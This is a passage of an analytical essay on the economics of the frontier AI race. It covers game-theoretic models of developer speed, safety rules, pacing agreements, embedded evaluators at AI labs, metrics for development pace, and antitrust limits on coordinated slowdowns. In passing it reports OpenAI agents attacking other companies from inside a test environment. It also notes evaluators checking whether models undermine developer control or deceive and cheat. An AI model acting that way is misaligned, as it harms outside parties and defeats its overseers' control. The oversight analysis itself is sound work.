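A racing developer therefore accepts the delay only if

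*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*,

which is the same as

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

A common rule delays everyone together. The hazard falls by the full *V*, nobody loses ground to a rival, and the only cost is *r*. The industry as a whole should accept the delay if

*V* ≥ *r*.

In the baseline, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, *k* is 7.5% and *p* is one half.

| Reason for a racing developer to refuse a month's delay | Formula | Percent a month |
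|---|---|---|
| It gets its money later | *r* | 0.25 |
| It ignores the hazard to its rivals | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| It may lose the prize | *k*(*N* − 1)*p* | 7.5 |
| Total | *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p* | about 8.3 |

A racing developer will wait a month only if waiting would cut the total hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule, a cut 33 times smaller (0.0025) is enough.

A safety rule doesn't change the terms in the table, but it does change *V*, because a delay removes less hazard when models are safer. Developers then have less reason to wait, so they speed up.

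### What a common rule achieves

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the research share at the level best for the three developers together.

| Case | Capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
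| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% involves a research share of 0.06%, which is practically a halt, and would postpone the end of the takeoff period by more than four years. If governments will accept only a year's delay, the most that Amodei thinks democracies can risk, the best common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

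### What safety rules achieve

In Gan's model, a safety rule makes every developer raise its safety share from 5% to 25% but leaves each free to choose its speed. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. If they had stayed at 50%, the probability would have been about 46%, according to the model's equations. Speeding up therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the safety gain.

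The safety rule does better than the comparison with 6% suggests. It achieves about three quarters of what the best common rule could achieve with a 12-month delay, without delaying anything. The two measures also work better together. The table below uses the same equations and adds a 20% limit on capability research.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
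|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| Minimum for safety | 75% | 25% | 16 months | 54% |
| Limit on capability research | 20% | 5% | 24 months | 63% |
| Both | 20% | 25% | 24 months | 29% |

With both rules, researchers learn faster and have longer to learn before the most dangerous models arrive. A delay of less than six months is then worth more than a year's delay without the extra safety work. Developers would also have 55% of their computing power left for customers, compared with 45% in the unregulated race.

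A companion paper makes a stronger case for safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan supposes that a regulator limits both how long any capability may be delayed and how much service customers may lose. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous world. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point, partly because delaying better models counts toward the limit on customer losses. The calculation also keeps capabilities on schedule, so developers cannot speed up in response.

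The source of the computing power also matters in practice. OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A company that takes this computing power from serving customers can develop new models as fast as before, but if it takes it from capability research, the safety measure also slows the race.

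Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow developers down. Its audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up. Turning the four layers of controls into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its own speed. This conclusion follows almost automatically from Gan's model, which has no board committee that could delay a dangerous project and no auditor whose criticism could embarrass a company into waiting. The objection is sound for audits that only check whether a company has followed its own procedures, but weaker against an evaluator that can stop a release, as in Amodei's June proposal.

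### One careful developer, or none with a lead

When only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the reduction comes from the careful developer's own projects. Even if its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would have fallen to about 61%.

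Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. In the model's baseline, they hardly react when one developer slows down slightly, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. When OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, Anthropic saw no need to do the same, according to Constantin. That is consistent with the model, but Anthropic may have thought its own AI systems were under better control.

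The model's most surprising result is that open research would lead developers to choose a slower pace without being ordered to. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, no developer could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so doing more research would bring forward the benefits and the dangers for everyone in the same proportion. A developer would therefore accept a month's delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, just as it would under a common rule.

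Gan presents fully open research as an ideal. In practice, a company that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some research private can still try to win. In the model, the shared research effort is the average of what the developers put in, so three companies that pool their discoveries advance no faster than one working alone. But faster progress is one of the main reasons scientists share results. Open research probably weakens the reward for being first, but the model can't show that it would slow AI development overall.

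### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Structural change would be most useful if the prize were the main cause of the race. To test this, Gan makes the prize independent of speed, as if the developers drew lots for it, and lets them choose their own speed again. Research falls to 0.33% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 12%. The prize therefore accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) by which the probability of catastrophe is higher in the race than under the common rule.

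The prize explains much less of the gap, only 39%, if each developer must first count all the hazard from its own projects, as a perfect liability law might require. Developers would then wait whenever a month's delay cut the hazard by at least 2.75%. Research would fall to 3.1% and the probability of catastrophe to 33%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same chance of winning. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the prize.

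The prize explains less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize explains 44% of the gap on average. Most of the gap then comes from developers ignoring the harm to their rivals, which strengthens the case for liability relative to a smaller prize. Below about 12%, the prize isn't needed to explain how fast developers race in the model. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. Those estimates also cover futures without a rapid takeoff, so the probability given a rapid takeoff should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

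### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, who based them on judgment. No one measured the 7.5% that the prize contributes to the hurdle, either. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then chose the value of *k* that produces that share. Gan therefore attributes to the prize any haste that the discount rate and the shared hazard do not explain, including any that really comes from overconfidence or a need for revenue.

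In the takeoff model, halving the advantage of a head start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Emery-Xu and colleagues used a different model and also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead decides the winner, so the direction of the effect has more support than its size.

The model also holds safety effort fixed. Developers can't cut their safety work to get ahead, which is the behavior safety rules are supposed to prevent. If they dropped all dedicated safety research and kept the same speed, the equations would put the probability of catastrophe at about 94%. A rule that kept safety research at 5% would lower that probability by almost 20 percentage points, but the model doesn't count this benefit.

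Because the model leaves out income during the race, developers can stop serving customers. They do so when the safety share rises to 25%, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. A real company that did this would soon run short of money, so it probably couldn't speed up as much.

Each developer also has to choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, even though three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months. The model therefore can't test a rule that allows fast progress at first and slows it near the end, as Bostrom recommends. Such a rule might make AI safer with less delay.

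The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. If researchers learned nothing while they waited, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to existing models, so racing developers wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it. If safety research depended more on computing power than on time, a minimum safety share would work better than it does here, and a speed limit would work worse.

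### Rules that lower safety

A rule can also change the behaviour of companies it doesn't cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a health-care company, that adapts the model for its field. The developer first invests in performance and safety, the specialist then adds to both, and they share the revenue.

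In the simplest version, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product has 0.5. Suppose a new law requires the specialist's product to have at least 0.4. The product already passes, but the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 with or without help. The developer can stop investing in safety, which loses it a little revenue but saves the whole expense. The specialist then does the minimum, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

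A safety minimum can backfire when the law mainly binds the specialist and requires no more safety than the market already provides. Both companies must also be willing to invest in safety and performance without the law, which rules out cases where safety work makes performance much more expensive. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, there is always some weak minimum that backfires if each company's costs rise with the square of its investment.

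A safety minimum for the developer alone doesn't backfire, because the developer has nobody earlier in the chain to leave the work to. Minimums for both companies can benefit both. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles the product's safety and raises both companies' profits. Each company would have liked the other to do more, but without a rule neither could trust the other's promise to do so.

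The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on developers, so this result doesn't count against them. It would be a good argument against regulating only the hospitals and banks that use AI. But the model has no competing developers and no risk of catastrophe, so it can't show whether a well-placed rule would slow a race or speed it up.

### Races that need rules and races that don't

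Safety rules may also do harm if a government applies them to the wrong kind of race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this in *To regulate or not*, using a model in which unsafe companies move faster than safe ones but risk a disaster. Han and others later used the same basic model to study voluntary pledges. If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the final prize is large, there are three kinds of race in the model, with a disaster risk below 33%, between 33% and 78%, or above 78%.

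| Risk of disaster for an unsafe company | What companies tend to do | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Take risks, and do better for it | Companies lose |
| 33% to 78% | Take risks, although all would do better if all were safe | Companies gain |
| Above 78% | Act safely without a rule | Little change |

Adding more companies widens the range in which a rule helps, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins.

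Those results are for short races. In one example, a race of 100 steps has a final prize of 10,000, so the prize is worth 100 per step, while the market pays only 4 per step. If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per step and companies care more about steady income. Most then act safely without a rule. When the risk is low, they may be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to move faster.

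This supports making the final prize smaller. The length of the race matters only because it determines how that prize compares with income along the way, so a smaller prize should have a similar effect to a longer race. Companies would become more careful even if no regulator checked what they did.

The thresholds are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. One version of the model spreads the damage among all the competitors, but none includes harm to the public.

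High risk may also not be enough to make companies careful. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants played no more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. This differs from the paper's simplified model, in which unsafe play is stable at 10% and 60%, but the only stable strategy at 90% is a conditionally safe one, which takes account of what the rival does.

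Governments could reward careful companies instead of punishing careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that punishment can slow unsafe companies but can also hold back useful innovation, whereas rewards can speed up safe companies while keeping their choices safe. Speeding up safe companies is an advantage if the aim is to get safe products sooner, but it is less attractive to someone who thinks even careful developers are moving too fast for safety research to keep up.

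### Evidence that would decide

Han and colleagues observed in March 2026 that few researchers had tried to estimate the effects of AI regulation, and that most existing models assume the winner takes everything. The most useful evidence would be a record of how developers divide their computing power before and after a strict safety rule takes effect. If capability research rose sharply, the developers would be offsetting the safety gain. If it stayed the same or fell, the case for limiting speed as well would be weaker.

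Some of these figures are starting to appear. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate computing power, how much of their research is done by AI and how well they oversee their AI agents. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The takeoff model's 5% is a share of all computing power, including what customers use, and corresponds to about 9% of research computing power. Anthropic's 6% is lower than that 9%, but it covers only one week at one company.

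The assumption that computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, looks reasonable. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic's spending grew at that rate and OpenAI's tripled each year. Spending isn't the same as capacity, because prices change, but the result doesn't depend much on this input. Even if computing power doubled only every 20 months, removing the prize first would still close 89% of the gap between the race and the common rule.

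Measuring how a company responds to a rule requires agreement on what counts as capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every task with the computing power it uses, and that auditors then classify the tasks. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That should be accurate enough to detect a rise in capability research from 50% to 75%, which the takeoff model gives for a safety share of 25%. A rise from 50% to 59%, which it gives for a safety share of 10%, would be much harder to distinguish from error.

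Developers could test how much extra time helps safety work by giving some teams more computing power and others a longer deadline for the same problem. If the teams with more computing power did just as well, requiring a minimum level of safety spending might be enough. Researchers could also use sales data to help assess the takeoff model's assumption that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning by 2.5. They could look at how many customers a company gains when it releases the best model, and how many it keeps after a rival catches up.

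## Can a slower pace hold, and can it be checked?

Developers in Gan's model race even when the probability of catastrophe is 75%, partly because each must choose one speed at the start and keep to it. Real developers can watch their rivals and change speed in response. Fudenberg and Koh asked whether this ability alone could make two profit-seeking companies slow down without a government forcing them to.

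### When companies hold back by themselves

In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, representing what researchers know how to control, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The companies face no danger while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster, which can grow as it moves further beyond. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

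At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of *a* a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, *b*. If both race, their profits grow at *a* − *b*. If they pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold, they take no risk, but their profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*). Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to their growth, and pacing is at least as good for both of them if

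effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The effective hazard is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing rate does.

If *a* − *b* is 10% a year and *g* is 0.5, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and by 5% at the slower pace, so the cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year.

Above that cutoff, both companies would be better off pacing, but they may still race. If both slow down, each loses some growth but suffers less from its rival's progress. A company that slows down alone loses that growth and still faces its rival's full progress. Racing therefore remains a stable outcome until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, this higher cutoff is 10% a year.

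| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Only racing | Below 5% a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 5% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Only pacing | Above 10% a year |

Between the cutoffs, what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing too. That small loss is enough to keep it racing if it expects its rival to race. A common rule could be very effective here, because a company that expects its rival to slow down gains nothing by racing.

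Faster safety research also helps. If *g* were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, because the safe pace would be nearly as fast as racing. But if safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long and the leader's existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

These results are less reassuring than they sound. In the example, companies facing a hazard of 4% a year would race, even though the probability of disaster within ten years would be about 33%. Companies count only their own lost profits, so the public could want a slower pace at a much lower hazard than they would. Profits in a booming industry can also grow by much more than 10% a year. If racing doubled both companies' profits every year, the lower cutoff would be about 35% a year. A boom they expected to end soon would give them less reason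 to race. Developers that disagree about the size of the risk might also fail to settle on the same pace.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Pacing also depends on each company noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only once it is deployed. With a delay of *L*, a company that secretly races against a pacing rival builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is a year, the lead is worth six months of full-speed work. The rival will then race too, but it can never catch up because both have the same top speed.

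Above the higher cutoff, pacing can hold however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous even with a secret lead. Between the cutoffs, it generally holds only if the delay is short. Suppose the companies in the example discount future profits by 15% a year and the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant 5.5%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, pacing then holds if the delay is no longer than about a year. At a hazard of 5.1%, the limit is about ten weeks. The limit is also shorter in a faster industry. If every rate in the 5.5% case, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the limit would be about five weeks instead of about a year.

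Secrecy is probably more tempting in reality than in the model, where a new capability brings neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. A developer can use an unreleased AI model to speed up its own research, and harm can occur during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies from inside a test environment. There is also a gap between internal and public models. The chart of model performance that OpenAI published in November includes an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

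Limits on release do little to slow a race. They can protect the public from misuse and reduce the income from a rushed model, but the developer can still use that model to build the next one. A developer that builds a new model every 120 days would complete three more during a one-year ban on releases. When the ban ended, it could immediately release the most advanced of them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this build-up an "overhang".

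Testing a finished model shortly before release has the same limitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how a company supervises its models, which outsiders can't learn by testing the models alone.

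### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

METR had already tried something similar on a smaller scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In October, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto publication, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.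 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as additional evaluators and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

A study that METR published in November is the best example so far of what inside access can reveal. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

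METR also saw how Anthropic's private account differed from its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below double and included a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the evidence.

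Readers of the November study had to take much of it on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where the redactions affected its conclusions.

This is a problem for a pacing agreement, because rivals will keep to it only if they know how fast everyone else is going. Evaluators could partly solve this by certifying whether a company had stayed within a limit, without publishing the methods behind its progress. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten the period in which a company can race without being detected.

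OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
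| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and probably its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |

The restriction on Transluce matters most for pacing, because outsiders can't study internal models for themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

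Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

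Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). More basically, none of the four is assigned to measure how fast OpenAI is developing AI. They may find dangerous behaviour, but they could do their work well without noticing that the company had exceeded a limit on its pace of development.

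### The precedent of bank examiners

Amodei models embedded evaluators on the American practice of placing government examiners inside large banks. These examiners see internal records, talk to staff and can raise problems long before outsiders would notice them.

Placing examiners inside a bank does not ensure that they act on the problems there. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades in London. A Senate subcommittee concluded the next year that the regulator had failed to investigate when the trading unit repeatedly exceeded its risk limits. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve admitted in its own review that its supervisors had not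 acted forcefully enough on the problems they found.

Bank examiners have legal authority, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such close ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

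The objection about authority is convincing for a voluntary scheme, but it would be much weaker under the legislation Amodei proposed in November, which would require embedded evaluators. Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, METR can also tell the public that a company has ignored a warning, so that customers, employees and legislators can respond.

### What evaluators would have to measure

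Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but it can be a poor guide to how fast AI is advancing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) found that algorithmic progress, or better ways of using the same hardware, has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26, so it would not cover these models.

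Suppose that developers' computing power quadruples each year and that better algorithms make each unit eight times as productive. That is five doublings a year, two from hardware and three from algorithms, so freezing computing power would still leave three. By Brinsa's account, METR, in its study of Anthropic, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. An inspector who counted only the computing power used for training would have missed the change.

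Researchers still need computing power to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit how much of it a company may use for capability research could therefore slow both kinds of progress. By contrast, a cap on the size of each training run would leave most research unaffected.

In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means a better model, whether the improvement came from more hardware or better algorithms. OpenAI published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as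 fast.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) cites figures from the article that show how much this omission can matter.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
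| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves.

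Larsen and colleagues would still welcome such a limit, because it would give people some more time and companies could add to it later. They think it would need technical auditors who can read a company's training code and data. They also point out that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, so a company that left the agreement could quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

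Capability scores, which combine the results of many tests, include the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, used its public index to show that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Outsiders can calculate such an index only for models they can test, so the results come too late to catch a secret race. Evaluators inside a company don't have to wait, but their estimates are still rough. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If a rule required Anthropic to return to its earlier pace, these estimates would put it anywhere from 10% over the limit to almost three times the limit.

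The share of research done by AI, one of the measures Anthropic has proposed publishing, is worth watching as an early warning, but it should not be based on staff impressions. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, yet METR found that the models were improving only about twice as fast. These figures can differ because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

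A limit on risk itself would come closest to what people care about, but evaluators can't measure risk directly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It found that a staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Outside reviewers can correct errors like these, and Anthropic was expected to revise the document. But the verdict still depended on judgment, and a company under competitive pressure would have reason to dispute that judgment.

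A workable speed limit would probably use the division of computing power as its legal test, because auditors can check that division against records. Capability scores could then show whether the limit was slowing progress as intended. Anthropic also favours combining several measures and plans to share data with OpenAI.

### What a year of reports could settle

Evaluators could easily check a waiting period, such as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted, if they knew when a model was ready and when staff began using it to build the next one. METR has already used a similar date in its study, the day most Anthropic employees gained access to a model. If evaluators recorded these dates at every developer, they could also calculate how long new capabilities stay hidden. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay determines whether pacing can hold.

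The reports could also show whether companies act on what evaluators tell them. A list of unresolved findings, with the date of each, would have warned the public about Silicon Valley Bank. A similar list for an AI developer would show whether it fixes problems before training its next model.

Changes in pace would be harder to establish. METR's main estimate of 1.9 had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If this is a 95% interval and METR measured Anthropic's pace again a year later with the same precision, it would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a drop of half, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a drop of a quarter. Because the scores could miss a modest slowdown, evaluators would also have to rely on records of computing power.

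A year of reports would not show whether a company would keep to a slower pace after a rival pulled ahead, unless a rival did so during that year. The reports also would not cover developers that refuse to admit evaluators, including state projects abroad.

The largest unknown would be how fast safety research is advancing. With *a* − *b* at 10%, pacing becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 1% a year if *g* is 0.9, and 9% a year if *g* is 0.1. Nobody has measured *g*. Evaluators could start measuring it by running the same safety tests on every new model and reporting whether the results improve as quickly as the capability scores.

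## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Evaluators could help developers keep to a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but agreeing on that limit might be illegal. Competition law aims to stop rivals from making agreements that leave them better off than competing would, because the gain usually comes at customers' expense. A judge may see two companies that agree to improve their products more slowly as a cartel.

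### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost every contract, so courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that neither could make alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well.

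A few kinds of agreement between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning a court will not consider the companies' reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could count as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

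Courts sometimes make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams can't stage a competition without agreeing on some rules. Felstead notes that courts may also hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar type of agreement outright. AI developers could argue that a safety pause is unfamiliar, but they couldn't rely on the reasoning in *NCAA* because their products don't depend on an agreement to pause.

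The closest case is an American one about smog. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and had delayed installing them. The arrangement had begun as shared research on a public problem. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the court never ruled on whether slowing research together is illegal per se. Unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the AI systems that developers would delay might endanger it, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes no obvious allowance for that difference.

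The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. But Article 101 has a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop selling the least efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefit. To qualify, AI developers that agreed on a pace of development would have to show that they still competed on something important, such as price or service.

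### Whether safety counts as a benefit

American courts have been less receptive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good, so an industry that wants an exception has to persuade Congress. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar argument from Indiana dentists, who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients from bad treatment decisions.

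Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more charitably because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. This only partly distinguishes AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

Developers would do better to argue that safety improves competition. Customers want reliable models but can't easily tell which ones are reliable. A shared test would let customers compare models, which would give developers more reason to compete on safety. This argument is respectable under the rule of reason, but it supports shared tests much better than a shared speed limit. The main argument for a speed limit is that each developer will rush as long as its rivals are free to. That amounts to saying that competition itself is the danger, which is the argument a court is least able to accept under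 *Professional Engineers*.

### The lawsuit against four developers

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 over the events of September 2026. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei published his plan (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs are from Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*) and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

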